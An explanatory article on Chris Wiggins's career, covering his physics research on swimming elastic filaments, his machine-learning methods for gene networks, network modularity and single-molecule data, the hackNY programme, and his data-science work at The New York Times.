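# Chris Wiggins: from theoretical physics to data science at Columbia, The New York Times and CNN

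## How did Chris Wiggins get from physics to a Columbia professorship?

Chris Wiggins is an applied mathematician at Columbia University. He trained as a theoretical physicist and has spent most of his career applying machine learning, first to biology and later also to the news business. He co-founded the student programme hackNY and was chief data scientist of The New York Times for more than a decade. In April 2026 he became head of machine learning and AI science at CNN, according to Columbia College's *Chris Wiggins CC’93 Lends His Expertise as AI Adviser* (2026). He and the historian Matthew L. Jones wrote *How Data Happened*, a history of data and the power it confers.

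Machine learning methods fit a model to data so that it can describe, predict or choose, instead of following rules written by hand. Data science uses statistics, machine learning and software to answer questions for a science or an organisation. The statistician William Cleveland of Bell Labs set out a plan for a "new field of data science" in 2001, as the operations research society INFORMS recounts in *Data Science at The New York Times* (2021).

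### Education and appointments

Wiggins earned a BA in physics, with a minor in mathematics, at Columbia College in 1993 and a PhD in theoretical physics at Princeton in 1998. The dates come from the curriculum vitae in Columbia University's *Chris H. Wiggins*. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Chris H. Wiggins* lists his dissertation as "Elastohydrodynamics in the Biophysical Context" and his adviser as the physicist Raymond Goldstein. Elastohydrodynamics is the study of how flexible bodies move in a viscous fluid.

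From 1998 to 2001 Wiggins did postdoctoral work as a Courant Instructor at New York University's Courant Institute, a centre for applied mathematics. He also held a postdoctoral research fellowship from the US National Science Foundation over the same period, and in 1998 he was a visiting postdoctoral researcher at the Institut Curie in Paris.

At Courant, Wiggins was still working on mechanics. He was the last author of *Dynamic Patterns and Self-Knotting of a Driven Hanging Chain* (Belmonte, Shelley and colleagues, 2001), for which the team shook a hanging chain up and down and recorded its very different motions, including some in which the chain tied itself in a knot. Andrew Belmonte later explained in a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, *Graduate Student Colloquium* (2002), that a nonlinear wave equation describes the motion and that knots can form because the chain cannot pass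 through itself.

Columbia hired Wiggins as an assistant professor in 2001, after a summer at the Hahn-Meitner Institut in Berlin, and made him an associate professor in 2006. He still held that rank in June 2026. His home department is Applied Physics and Applied Mathematics, and Columbia Engineering's *Chris Wiggins* also lists him as an associate professor of systems biology, the field that studies how genes, proteins and cells work together. He is affiliated faculty in statistics and a founding member of the executive committee of the university's Data Science Institute. Columbia University's *Wiggins Takes on New Leadership and Research Roles in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 he also became an adviser to the dean of Columbia College on AI strategy and a visiting professor in the University of Edinburgh's School of Social and Political Science, a post he holds until 2029.

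The American Physical Society elected him a Fellow in 2014 for "pioneering work in computational biology", according to the citation reproduced in Columbia University's *Wiggins Elected APS Fellow* (2014). The citation also mentions machine learning, statistical inference and information theory, but not the physics of filaments, the subject of his doctorate.

### Why a stiff swimmer goes nowhere

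The core of Wiggins's doctoral research appears in a short 1998 paper with Goldstein, *Flexive and Propulsive Dynamics of Elastica at Low Reynolds Numbers*, which asks how a flexible thread can push itself through a fluid when someone waves one end of it. The question arises because swimming is different for a cell than for a fish. *Trapping and Wiggling*, a longer companion paper by Wiggins, Riveline and colleagues from the same year, estimates that for an object a few micrometres long, friction with the fluid outweighs inertia about a million times over. An object that small moves only while something pushes it, and its speed, not its acceleration, is proportional to the push.

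A film of such a flow therefore looks just as plausible when run backwards. In a well-known 1977 lecture, the physicist Edward Purcell illustrated the consequence with a scallop that can only open and shut its shell. Closing the shell moves the scallop one way, and opening it retraces the same shapes and moves the scallop back by the same amount, however fast each stroke is. Physicists call the principle that a motion that looks the same in reverse produces no net travel the scallop theorem. A swimmer with one stiff arm also makes no net progress, because its arm has one hinge and can only go back along the path it came by.

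Purcell saw two ways out. A swimmer can turn a corkscrew, as many bacteria do, or it can wave an elastic arm. Physicists had studied the corkscrew thoroughly and the elastic arm hardly at all, and Wiggins and Goldstein took up the arm. Their starting point is an equation for the shape of a thread that bends only slightly:

y_t = −(A/ζ) y_xxxx

Here y is the sideways displacement of the thread at distance x along it and time t. Subscripts denote derivatives, so y_t is the sideways velocity of a point on the thread, and y_xxxx is the fourth derivative of y with respect to x. A is the bending modulus, a measure of stiffness. The drag coefficient ζ is the friction per unit length per unit of sideways speed. It grows with the viscosity of the fluid and depends weakly on how slender the thread is.

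The equation balances the thread's bending force against drag. For gentle bends, the curvature is y_xx, and the bending energy is A/2 times the square of the curvature, summed along the thread. The bending force acts to lower this energy, and calculus gives it as −A y_xxxx per unit length. Drag resists the motion with a force of ζ y_t per unit length. Because of the fourth derivative, a wiggle half as long straightens sixteen times as fast.

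Now suppose that someone swings one end from side to side at an angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of cycles per second. The three quantities A, ζ and ω combine into a single length:

ℓ = (A/ζω)^(1/4)

This length sets how far bending reaches into the thread from the driven end. A thread much shorter than ℓ swings like a rigid rod, pivoting about a point two-thirds of the way along, and the scallop theorem applies to it. In a longer thread, the far parts lag behind the driven end, so the thread no longer goes through the same shapes in reverse on the way back. This breaks the symmetry that prevents travel. The solution for a very long thread contains two waves, one travelling away from the driven end and the other towards it. The outgoing wave dominates because it dies away more slowly, and the thread pushes its driven end forwards.

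Averaged over a cycle, the thrust that Wiggins and Goldstein calculated is

F = (y₀² ζω / 4√2) × Y(L/ℓ)

where y₀ is how far the end swings to either side, L is the length of the thread, and Y is a pure number that depends only on the ratio L/ℓ. For short threads Y is close to (11/3360)(L/ℓ)⁴. A thread of length ℓ therefore produces about a third of one per cent of the thrust of an endlessly long one, for which Y is 1. In between Y has a maximum, at L = 4.07ℓ, which Wiggins and Goldstein had not expected. The peak is fairly low. The long-thread formula of Wiggins and colleagues puts it about 17 per cent above the value for an endless thread. Efficiency falls off more sharply past its own best length of about 4ℓ, because the nearly straight far end adds drag and little push.

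The result also has a geometrical interpretation. Over one cycle, a plot of the thread's angle at its driven end against the area between the thread and its resting line traces an ellipse, and the thrust is proportional to the area inside. For a stiff rod, the ellipse collapses to a line with no area, so there is no thrust, consistent with the scallop theorem.

Actin, a protein in the internal skeleton of cells, shows the sizes involved. Its stiffness divided by the thermal energy kT is about 7.4 micrometres, which makes A about 3.1 × 10⁻²⁶ joule-metres at room temperature. In water, a filament 10 micrometres long and 8 nanometres thick has a ζ of about 0.0018 pascal-seconds. At one cycle a second, ω is 6.28 per second, so A/ζω is about 2.8 × 10⁻²⁴ metres to the fourth power, and its fourth root ℓ is roughly 1.3 micrometres. Thrust should then peak for a filament 4.07 times as long, or just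 over 5 micrometres. Raising the frequency sixteenfold halves both lengths, to about 0.65 and 2.6 micrometres.

### Actin, microtubules and a robot tail

The figure of 7.4 micrometres comes from an experiment that Wiggins and Goldstein did with Daniel Riveline and Albrecht Ott of the Institut Curie, reported in *Elastohydrodynamic study of actin filaments using fluorescence microscopy* (1997). They attached a plastic bead one micrometre wide to one end of a glowing actin filament, held the bead in optical tweezers (a focused laser beam that traps small objects), and swung it from side to side at between 0.1 and 6 cycles a second. They selected 221 images of about 30 filaments, traced each shape with a computer mouse, and fitted it to the theoretical curve with ℓ as the only adjustable number.

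The fitted ℓ was inversely proportional to frequency raised to the power 0.26 ± 0.04; the theoretical exponent is 0.25. With the exponent fixed at 0.25, the fit gave a persistence length, A/kT, of 7.4 ± 0.2 micrometres. This is roughly the distance over which random thermal motion bends a filament noticeably.

That margin of error is too narrow. A depends on the fourth power of ℓ, so an error of 5 per cent in ℓ becomes one of more than 20 per cent in A. The swings were also larger than the theory of gentle bends allows. Wiggins and colleagues therefore treated their figure as a lower bound and thought the true value might be up to 1.5 times greater, about 11 micrometres. Other methods had by then given values from 0.5 to 18 micrometres. The agreement on the exponent is the more reliable result because it does not depend on knowing the drag or the temperature exactly.

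Calculating a filament's stiffness from its observed shapes is a small case of inference, the recovery of hidden quantities from data. *Trapping and Wiggling* includes a second case. Another group had bent microtubules, which are much stiffer filaments in cells, and timed how fast they straightened on release. Wiggins and colleagues reanalysed the method and found that the group had wrongly treated the relaxing filament as a rotating rod and had used the drag for motion along the filament instead of across it. With typical numbers, the two errors together made microtubules seem about 30 per cent less stiff than they are.

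Wiggins and colleagues expected actin to produce a thrust of about 0.03 piconewtons, which would shift the trapped bead by 1.5 nanometres, at the edge of what they could observe. The first measurement of the thrust came in 2006, from a much larger device. *Experimental Investigations of Elastic Tail Propulsion at Low Reynolds Number* describes a robot about 8 centimetres long that Yu, Lauga and Hosoi built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They gave it a steel wire tail 18 to 30 centimetres long and put it in silicone oil about three thousand times as viscous as water, so that friction would dominate at that size as it does for a microbe. A motor rocked the tail while strain gauges on a supporting beam recorded the force.

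The measured forces agreed closely with the theory without any fitting. They peaked at a tail length of about 2.1ℓ, as the theory predicts for this kind of driving. This differs from 4.07 because Yu and colleagues held the base of the tail in place and varied its angle, whereas Wiggins and Goldstein had moved the end from side to side and left its angle free. The experiment thus supports the equation and the existence of a best length, but does not test the value 4.07. Yu and colleagues also found that the equation for gentle bends still gave the right force for swings well beyond the range where it strictly applies.

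They corrected the original formula for thrust. Wiggins and Goldstein had added up the force incorrectly and left out a factor that depends on the difference between the drag across the tail and the drag along it. A tail with equal drag in both directions would produce no thrust. For a very slender filament, the drag along it is about half the drag across it, so the correction roughly halves the predicted thrust, but it does not change the best tail length. The robot was also fixed to its beam. In early trials of a free swimmer, the body rotated in reaction to the tail, which noticeably changed the tail's shapes and the force.

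The two 1998 papers are still in use: *Elasto-Hydrodynamic Propulsion of a Magnetically Actuated Filament* (2026) cites both.

### From filaments to genomes

Wiggins explained why he left this subject in a 2023 interview for SuperDataScience's *How Data Happened*. When he began graduate school in 1993, he wanted to see how the methods and mindset of physics could help with problems in biology. Biologists at the time found such work entertaining at best, as long as it stayed out of their way. In 1995 a research team published the whole genome of the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, the first free-living organism to be sequenced. Wiggins said it was clear to anyone paying attention that flies, mice and humans would follow. By the time he finished his PhD, biologists were writing that they needed people who could make sense of data.

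It was unclear what making sense of it would involve. Wiggins read the new papers but could not tell the good ones from the bad. He decided the only way to learn was "to get in the ring" and try the methods himself on biological questions.

An account given 25 years later may be tidier than the events were, and Wiggins told Columbia College in 2026 that people tend to understand their careers only after the fact. The chain paper of 2001 suggests that the change took several years. But his early writing shows what he would have to give up. *Trapping and Wiggling* opens by remarking that theoretical physicists had so far helped biology most where they could write down every force and motion explicitly, or where equilibrium statistical mechanics applied. That was true of an actin filament in water, which can be described by one equation with one unknown stiffness, but not of a genome with thousands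 of interacting genes.

In a later essay, *Data science in the natural sciences* (2012), Wiggins wrote that for three centuries much of science had derived simple models from first principles and then compared their predictions with new experiments. Where data are plentiful and nobody knows the underlying model, he wrote, researchers can instead use the data to choose among many competing models and to estimate the parameters of any one of them.

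## What did his machine-learning research in biology find?

Wiggins's research in biology covers gene activity, population genetics, microscope images, single molecules and networks, according to Columbia's Department of Systems Biology. Much of it is inference, like his earlier work on actin, but with no known equation to start from.

### Direct and indirect links between genes

A cell copies its active genes into messenger RNA, and a microarray measures the amount of this RNA for thousands of genes at once. Some genes code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off, so the activity of these genes tends to vary with that of their targets from sample to sample. But if gene A regulates B and B regulates C, the activity of A and C will also be related, even though A does not act on C directly.

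ARACNE (Algorithm for the Reconstruction of Accurate Cellular Networks) is a method for removing such indirect links. Adam Margolin, Ilya Nemenman, Katia Basso, Wiggins, Gustavo Stolovitzky, Riccardo Dalla Favera and Andrea Califano introduced it in *ARACNE* (2006). Califano's group at Columbia led the work.

The method measures how closely two genes are related by their mutual information:

I(x, y) = S(x) + S(y) − S(x, y)

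S is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, one multiplies each possible value's probability by the logarithm of that probability, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If two genes are each high or low with equal probability, each has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. If they always agree, the pair has only two equally likely combinations, so its entropy is also 0.69, which leaves a mutual information of 0.69. If they are independent, the pair has four equally likely combinations and an entropy of 1.39, so the mutual information is zero. Real expression levels vary continuously, so their mutual information can be higher. Mutual information is zero only when two genes are statistically independent, whereas a correlation coefficient can also be zero when they clearly depend on each other.

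ARACNE calculates the mutual information of every pair of genes and discards the pairs below a threshold, because even unrelated genes get a positive value when the number of samples is limited. Margolin and colleagues set the threshold by shuffling the expression values among the samples and recording how large the mutual information became by chance.

The remaining links still include many indirect ones. To remove them, ARACNE uses a theorem called the data processing inequality. If A and C interact only through B, then they cannot share more information than A and B do, or than B and C do. The algorithm therefore examines every triangle of linked genes and deletes its weakest link.

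In a triangle of links, the mutual information might be 0.8 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. If A affects C only through B, the rule correctly deletes the link between A and C. If A also regulates C directly, all three links are real. But if the three values are the same, the rule still deletes the link between A and C, because it uses only those values. It wrongly deletes the weakest link in every triangle of real links for the same reason.

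A tolerance makes the rule less strict. At 10 per cent, ARACNE deletes the weakest link only if its value is at most 90 per cent of the next weakest. Here that cutoff is 0.54, so ARACNE still deletes a link of 0.4 but would keep one of 0.55.

Margolin and colleagues proved that the method recovers a network exactly if the network has no loops, genes interact only in pairs, and the mutual information contains no error. They argued that real gene networks come close enough to the first condition because signals fade quickly as they pass from gene to gene. The second condition excludes some possible forms of control. For example, if gene C is active only when exactly one of genes A and B is active, each pair of genes may share no information, in which case ARACNE detects none of these interactions. ARACNE's links also have no direction, because the mutual information of A with B is the same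 as that of B with A. Meyer, Lafitte and Bontempi (2008) note this in *minet*, which describes a software package that includes ARACNE.

ARACNE found more of the true links in simulated networks of 100 genes and 200 interactions than two established methods did, at any reasonable level of precision. It also produced a network of some 129,000 interactions from about 340 samples of human B cells, a type of white blood cell. Margolin and colleagues checked the part of that network around c-MYC, a much-studied gene that can contribute to cancer. Of the 56 genes that ARACNE linked directly to c-MYC, 29 (52 per cent) were targets that biologists had already reported or that the team's laboratories confirmed, compared with an expected 11 per cent among genes picked at random. Among genes two links away, the share was 19 per cent.

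The drop from 52 to 19 per cent is good evidence that the method separates direct from indirect links. But it comes from a single gene with an unusually large number of connections, so it does not measure the accuracy of the other links. The remaining 27 genes are not necessarily errors, since nobody had a complete list of c-MYC targets. Margolin and colleagues described their aim as recovering some interactions with high confidence rather than all of them.

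*Accelerated parallel algorithm for gene network reverse engineering* (2017) describes ARACNE as one of the most widely applied algorithms of its kind. *hARACNe* (2013) extended ARACNE's test to higher-order versions of the data processing inequality.

### How the fruit fly's protein network grew

The structure of an interaction network also contains evidence of how the network formed. Wiggins, Manuel Middendorf and Etay Ziv, all at Columbia, looked for this evidence in a published map of which proteins of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* bind to each other. Researchers had proposed several growth processes for such networks, and usually supported each one by showing that it reproduced one or two overall features, such as the distribution of the number of links per protein. But with suitable settings, very different processes can reproduce the same features.

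In *Inferring Network Mechanisms* (2005), Middendorf, Ziv and Wiggins treated the choice of model as a classification problem. They simulated 1,000 networks from each of seven models, all with as many proteins and links as the real fly network. The main version of that network had 3,359 proteins and 2,795 links after the team removed the less reliable interactions.

In preferential attachment, one of the seven models, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Another model joins nodes at random. Two others imitate gene duplication. In duplication-mutation-complementation, each step copies a randomly chosen protein together with all its links. For each link, the process may then delete either the original link or the copied one, but never both, and it sometimes links the two proteins to each other. This reflects the idea that two copies of a gene can each lose different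 functions, after which the organism needs both. The other duplication model also lets the copy gain new links at random.

The team described each network by counting its small subgraphs, patterns such as triangles, chains, and chains that end in a loop. One version of the analysis used 148 patterns and another used 130. The classifier was a boosted decision tree, a set of yes-or-no tests on these counts. Boosting adds the tests one at a time, giving the most weight to networks that the earlier tests misclassified. Each test raises or lowers a score for each of the seven models, and the classifier assigns the network to the model with the highest total.

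The classifier was right 94.6 to 95.8 per cent of the time on simulated networks it had not been trained on. Most of its errors came from confusing preferential attachment with a variant in which older nodes attract fewer links, and the two models are equivalent for some settings. It almost never mistook one duplication model for the other.

The classifier assigned the fly network to the duplication-mutation-complementation model with a score of 8.2. The next-highest score was −6.8, for the other duplication model. Triangles and other loops were an important clue because the fly network has more of them than the other six models tend to produce. Duplication can create a triangle when a protein and its copy bind to each other and keep a common partner.

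Maps of protein interactions contain many false links, so the team replaced a growing share of the links with random ones and classified the network again. The scores barely changed until about 30 per cent of the links were random, and the result held until about 45 per cent were. This suggests that the result is robust to random errors, but not necessarily to a laboratory method that consistently misses or falsely detects certain kinds of link. The result was much weaker when the team included less reliable interactions from the start. The winning score fell to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 2.9 between repeated trainings.

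A classifier of this type has to pick one of the models its designers supply, even if all are wrong. Langendorf and Burgess (2021), in *Empirically Classifying Network Mechanisms*, built one that can also reject every model. They compared 373 real networks from biology, politics and other fields with five common growth processes, and 228 matched none. They also found that different mixtures of processes can produce networks that function identically.

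The fruit-fly study therefore shows that duplication with complementary losses fits much better than six alternatives, but it does not show that the network grew in exactly this way. A 2004 experiment that Middendorf and colleagues cite provides some outside support. In it, Wang, Yu and Long reported direct evidence of one such event in the fruit fly.

### How many groups does a network have?

Many networks contain groups of nodes that have more links to each other than to the rest of the network. Methods for finding these groups often require the user to specify how many there are, or fix the number indirectly through another setting. Jake Hofman, a physicist at Columbia, and Wiggins wanted to infer the number from the network itself. This is a model selection problem, and fit alone can't determine the number of groups, because a model with more groups always fits at least as well.

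*A Bayesian Approach to Network Modularity* (Hofman and Wiggins, 2007; published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2008) starts from a simple model of how a network might arise. The roll of a loaded die assigns each node to a group. The toss of a biased coin then determines whether each pair of nodes is linked, with one coin for pairs in the same group and another for pairs in different groups. The task is to infer from the links which group each node belongs to, how many groups there are, and the biases of the die and coins.

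They compared models with different numbers of groups by their evidence. A model's evidence is the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over all possible values of its parameters rather than calculated at the best ones. Evidence is low for a model that is too simple to fit the data well, and also for one so complex that it spreads its probability over many different data sets.

Coin tosses illustrate the effect. In one model, the coin is fair; in another, its chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of five heads in ten tosses is 0.25 under the fair model. The flexible model would match this if its chance of heads were set to one half, but averaged over all possible values it gives only 1/11, or 0.09. The evidence therefore favours the fair coin, without any separate penalty for complexity. For nine heads, the fair model gives 0.01 and the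 flexible model still gives 0.09, so the evidence favours the flexible model.

For a network, the average must also cover every way of assigning nodes to groups. With 115 nodes and 12 groups, there are about 10¹²⁴ ways, so Hofman and Wiggins used a variational approximation, a technique with roots in statistical physics. It replaces the exact probabilities with a simpler set in which each node's group is independent of the others. The algorithm estimates the groups from the current link probabilities, then the link probabilities from the groups, and repeats. Each round brings the simpler set closer to the exact one and raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence. The final bound is used in place of the evidence. Groups that the data do not support lose their nodes as the algorithm runs, so the user has to set only a maximum number of groups. Because the algorithm can get stuck at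 a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, users run it from several starting points.

Hofman and Wiggins tested their method on a weakness of the most popular alternative, which chooses groups to maximise a score called modularity. The score is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected by chance. The weakness appears in a ring of n cliques, each made of four nodes that all link to each other, with one link joining each clique to the next. The ring has 7n links. Merging two neighbouring cliques adds 1/(7n) to the share of links inside groups and 2/n² to the share expected by chance, so it raises the score when n is greater than 14. Maximising modularity then merges groups that are clearly separate, a failure that physicists call the resolution limit. Their method found the right number of cliques throughout the range they tried.

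They also applied it to the 2000 season of American college football, a network of 115 teams and 613 games. Teams play mostly within their own conference, and the algorithm received only the list of games. It found 12 groups, matching the number of conferences, and placed 105 of the 115 teams correctly. Most of the other ten were independent teams, which do not fit the model's definition of a group because they do not play mainly against each other.

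The independents illustrate the method's main limit. Latouche, Birmelé and Ambroise (2009), in *Variational Bayesian inference and complexity control for stochastic block models*, compared it with their own more general version, which allows a different link probability for every pair of groups. On simulated networks of 50 nodes divided into seven ordinary communities, Hofman and Wiggins's method found the right number of communities in 84 cases out of 100, and the general version in 13. The simpler model has only two link probabilities to estimate, which is an advantage with so few nodes. The general version did better when one of the groups consisted of hubs, nodes that link readily to every group. With five groups in all, it was right in 98 cases out of 100, and Hofman and Wiggins's method in 6.

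The two methods found 14 and 22 groups in a network of 605 chemical reactions in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Nobody knows the true number, but Latouche and colleagues showed that the simpler model had merged groups with different patterns of links.

They raised another doubt, which also applies to their own method. Choosing a model by the variational bound is safe only if the gap between the bound and the true evidence is small, or at least similar for all the models compared. They saw "no solid reason" to believe either, and nobody can check, because calculating the gap requires the true evidence, which the approximation was meant to avoid calculating. The case for the method therefore depends on tests with known answers, such as the rings and the simulated communities.

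### Counting the states of a single molecule

Biophysicists can use the same mathematics to count the shapes a molecule takes. They observe these shapes with single-molecule FRET (fluorescence resonance energy transfer), in which they attach two dyes to a molecule and excite one of them with light. At distances of about 1 to 10 nanometres, the excited dye passes energy to the other much more efficiently when the two are closer together. As the molecule changes shape, the ratio of the two colours the dyes emit jumps between levels. The experimenter wants to know how many levels there are and how often the molecule switches between them, but the signal is noisy.

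The molecule is usually described with a hidden Markov model. At each moment it is in one of K hidden states, and its next state depends only on its present one. The measured signal scatters around a typical value for each state. The hidden states correspond to the groups in a network, and K is again unknown.

Jonathan Bronson, Jingyi Fei, Hofman, the chemist Ruben Gonzalez and Wiggins applied evidence and the variational approximation to this model in *Learning Rates and States from Biophysical Time Series* (2009), and released the software as vbFRET. They simulated 2,000 recordings of a molecule with three states and compared vbFRET with an existing program that maximises the fit. The older program found too many states in 767 recordings and too few in 391. vbFRET found too many in 1 and too few in 232, so it was right in 88 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for the older program.

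Nearly all of its misses came from very noisy recordings. *Graphical models for inferring single molecule dynamics*, a 2010 tutorial by Bronson, Hofman and colleagues, explains that such misses are hard to avoid because if noise blurs two states together, the data no longer support counting them separately, even though both exist.

The opposite error turned up in real data from the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. vbFRET found a previously unknown third state about halfway between two familiar ones. It usually lasted for a single camera frame of 50 milliseconds. Bronson and colleagues suspected that the molecule had switched between the two familiar states in the middle of a frame, so the camera averaged their levels. They repeated the experiment with frames of 25 and 100 milliseconds. A real state should have filled more frames when the frames were shorter, but this one still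 filled about the same number. It also appeared in a larger share of the switches when the frames were longer. The team concluded that the third level, though present in the data, was mostly an artefact of the camera rather than a shape of the molecule.

vbFRET analysed each molecule separately, and researchers then had to match up the states of hundreds of molecules partly by hand. Its successor, ebFRET, analyses them together. van de Meent, Bronson and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchically-coupled hidden Markov models for learning kinetic rates from single-molecule data*, let each molecule have its own signal levels and switching rates, but assumed that these come from a common distribution, which the program learns from all the molecules at once. With four states, 36 numbers describe this distribution. In simulations, the gain in accuracy over the earlier approach was about as large as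 that from doubling the signal-to-noise ratio of the measurements. Gonzalez and Wiggins were again among the authors. A 2023 review, *Recent Advances in Single-Molecule Tracking and Imaging Techniques*, credits vbFRET to Wiggins's group and the successor to Gonzalez's.

Pooling the molecules still left the number of states uncertain. On real ribosome data, ebFRET's score kept rising as van de Meent and colleagues allowed more states. The rise disappeared when they simulated similar data that followed the model exactly. The real signals were lopsided around their typical values and had long tails, and the program used the additional states to fit these irregularities. The reliability of the number of states it reports therefore depends on how well the assumed shape of the noise matches the real noise.

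Researchers still use the program and still meet this difficulty. In *A spring-loaded grip-and-pull mechanism for stepwise RNA duplex unwinding by Xrn1* (2026), Rhee, Cho and colleagues studied an enzyme that breaks down RNA and can pull apart double strands as it goes. About three quarters of their recordings appeared to show three states, but the ebFRET score rose with the number of states until it levelled off at four. The team inferred that some steps were too quick for the camera to resolve.

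They checked the number of states with two other standard criteria, which penalise each additional parameter. Both kept improving beyond four states, though by less and less, so the researchers chose four partly by judging where the improvement became too small to matter.

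## What did he do at hackNY, The New York Times and CNN?

In 2010 Wiggins founded hackNY with Evan Korth, a computer scientist at New York University, and Hilary Mason of the link-shortening company Bitly. The non-profit organisation introduces students to start-ups. At the time, New York's start-ups were short of engineers, while the city's technical students usually went into banking. In Columbia Magazine's *Hacking It*, Wiggins recalled that a blogger had said the city had no good engineers, although Wiggins knew many among his own students. He also wanted to "help keep kids off the street – Wall Street", as he put it on hackNY's history page.

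### Matching students with start-ups

hackNY began with hackathons, short events at which teams build working software. At the first, in April 2010, students learned about new technologies, split into teams and built applications with them. They then showed the results to local founders, developers and investors, according to hackNY (2010), and three teams went on to present at the New York Tech Meetup. More than 200 students from 33 universities came to a 24-hour hackathon that October, as the Courant Institute's *Hackathon attracts 200 students and 14 Startups* (2010) reports. Fourteen companies demonstrated their APIs, sets of commands that let one program use another's data or functions, and the students built on those.

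The summer fellowship placed each student with a start-up for ten weeks. Each start-up had to have a problem for the student, a mentor and a place to work, according to hackNY (2011). The fellows lived together in free housing and attended lectures on joining or founding a company. For the first summer, hackNY chose 12 students from over 100 applicants, and more than 70 start-ups applied to host them (hackNY, 2010). The program had 35 fellows in 2011. In 2018 it took 19 from several hundred applicants, according to Brown CS's *Martha Edwards And Kalvin Lam Win hackNY Fellowships* (2018).

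hackNY has published two totals for its first 15 years, "300+" and "nearly 400" fellows. Neither can show how many of them would otherwise have gone into banking.

The fellowship changed as the city's technology industry grew. By 2023, fellows found their own internships before or during admission, and hackNY (2023) focused on shared housing and community. The 13 employers that hackNY (2025) listed included Google and JPMorganChase, one of the banks the programme had once offered an alternative to.

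In March 2026 hackNY announced a different kind of fellowship, the Public Interest Lab, in which early-career technologists work unpaid for non-profit organisations on nights and weekends. It is modelled on lawyers' pro bono work, which hackNY said took a century to become part of the profession. Fifteen fellows took part in the first summer, according to hackNY's *Meet the Class of 2026* (2026). hackNY's *New Board Member and Another Successful Summer!* (2026) reports that they presented their projects in Brooklyn on 8 August and that the partners included a community farm and a tenants' union.

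### From a sabbatical to chief data scientist

According to the NYU Center for Data Science, Wiggins had a semester's sabbatical from Columbia in autumn 2013, and a friend advised him to spend it at The New York Times because "it will be weird". Columbia announced his appointment as the paper's chief data scientist on 30 January 2014. Daily Research News' *New York Times Names First Chief Data Scientist* (2014) confirms that he was already working there when he got the title, so some sources date his start at the Times to 2013 and others to 2014. He worked there part-time and kept his post at Columbia.

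Wiggins told Evarts (2014), in *NY Times Taps Prof. Wiggins as Chief Data Scientist*, that the Times was creating a machine-learning group to learn from data about its articles and how readers found and read them. The business reason was that newspaper advertising had collapsed. US newspapers' advertising sales fell from $47 billion in 2005 to $19 billion in 2012, according to insideHPC's *The New York Times Hires a Chief Data Scientist* (2014), and online advertising had not made up the difference. The Times increasingly depended on subscribers, so it needed to know which ones were likely to leave.

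Wiggins described the group's place in the company in a 2019 talk, which the software company Domino Data Lab published as *Data Science at The New York Times*. He divided the Times into "church", the people who practise and defend journalism, and "state", everyone else, including his group. The group did not make the paper's data graphics or write articles, though it helped journalists when it could. At first, four managers separated him from the chief executive. By 2019 the head of the data department reported directly to the chief executive. *To succeed with data in the newsroom, put people first* (Larsen, 2023) reports that the team grew from two people to 22 by 2022.

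### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Wiggins sorted requests from colleagues into three kinds of modelling. Descriptive modelling finds structure in data. Predictive modelling forecasts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Prescriptive modelling chooses the action most likely to bring about a desired outcome. Larsen traces this scheme to one by the consultancy Gartner. Wiggins also matched each kind to a branch of machine learning: descriptive to unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without being given the right answers; predictive to supervised learning, which learns from examples with known answers; and prescriptive to reinforcement learning, which learns from the results of its own actions.

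The division helped him find out what people wanted. In his example, a colleague asks him to pick out a certain group of readers. When he asks why, the colleague says they want to know which of those readers will subscribe, which calls for a prediction. When he asks why again, the colleague says they want to know which readers should get a special offer, which calls for a prescription.

His main example of description was Readerscope, an advertising tool that the Times introduced in 2018. It combined data on the articles people read, their location, and information from other companies about who they might be, such as business decision-makers. A topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, sorted the articles into subjects. Readerscope then showed which subjects and articles were unusually popular with each group or in each place. The Times's advertising staff showed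 it to potential advertisers, and it also guided the design of their campaigns, according to WARC, a marketing research company. Wiggins said it made money but did not say how much.

On his first day at the Times, Wiggins emailed his manager to say that the company needed a model to predict which subscribers would cancel. Such a model learns from subscribers' past behaviour to estimate how likely each current subscriber is to leave. The product staff who used the results also wanted to know which behaviours were warning signs, so the team looked for models that were interpretable as well as accurate. Wiggins cited the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability, and random forests, which combine many trees, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability. Wiggins gave no figures for the model's accuracy or for how many subscribers it helped to keep.

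The Times also had to predict how many printed copies each shop would sell. Sending too many wastes paper and sending too few loses sales, a tradeoff that operations researchers call the newsvendor problem. The team's model used past sales to estimate the probability of each level of demand at each shop. The best number of copies to send follows from those probabilities and the costs. Suppose a sold copy earns $2 and an unsold one loses $1. If the chance of selling one more copy is p, sending it earns 2p − (1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive when p is above one third. The Times should therefore keep adding copies until the chance of selling the next one falls to a third.

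When a shop sells out, customers may have wanted more copies than it sold. Anne Bauer, a data scientist at the Times, explained that the model allows for this and is meant to maximize profit while limiting any fall in circulation. The team tested it on pairs of shops, using the new method in only one shop of each pair. Wiggins said these tests let him prove to the chief executive how many data scientists' salaries the method saved each year, but he did not give the number. He classed the problem as predictive, although its last step is deciding how many copies to send.

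Journalists used prediction too. In one project, Wiggins and his team worked with a reporter who was investigating defective Takata airbags. Their model flagged incident reports that might involve the airbags, so that the reporter could check those first. Larsen writes that the project led to a large recall, but offers no evidence of how much the model contributed.

### A bot that recommends stories

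Wiggins's best-documented example of prescription is Blossom, a tool that helped editors choose which stories to promote on social media. In 2015 the Times published more than 300 stories a day and put only about 50 on its main Facebook page, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times built a Slack bot* (2015). Blossom used the stories' content, their performance, and where the Times had already posted them to predict how much engagement a story would get on each social network with and without promotion. It then recommended what to post, and the editors made the final choice.

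The first working version of Blossom was written in the programming language Python, which editors were not going to use. The team considered a web application, but knew from experience that editors would not interrupt their work to use one. By then, the newsroom had started using Slack, a messaging program. Colin Russel, the developer who helped build Blossom, watched the editors at work, and the team turned it into a Slack bot that editors could question as they would a colleague. An editor could type "Blossom Facebook?" and get a list of suggestions. "We needed to meet the editors where they work," Wiggins said in the talk that Larsen reports.

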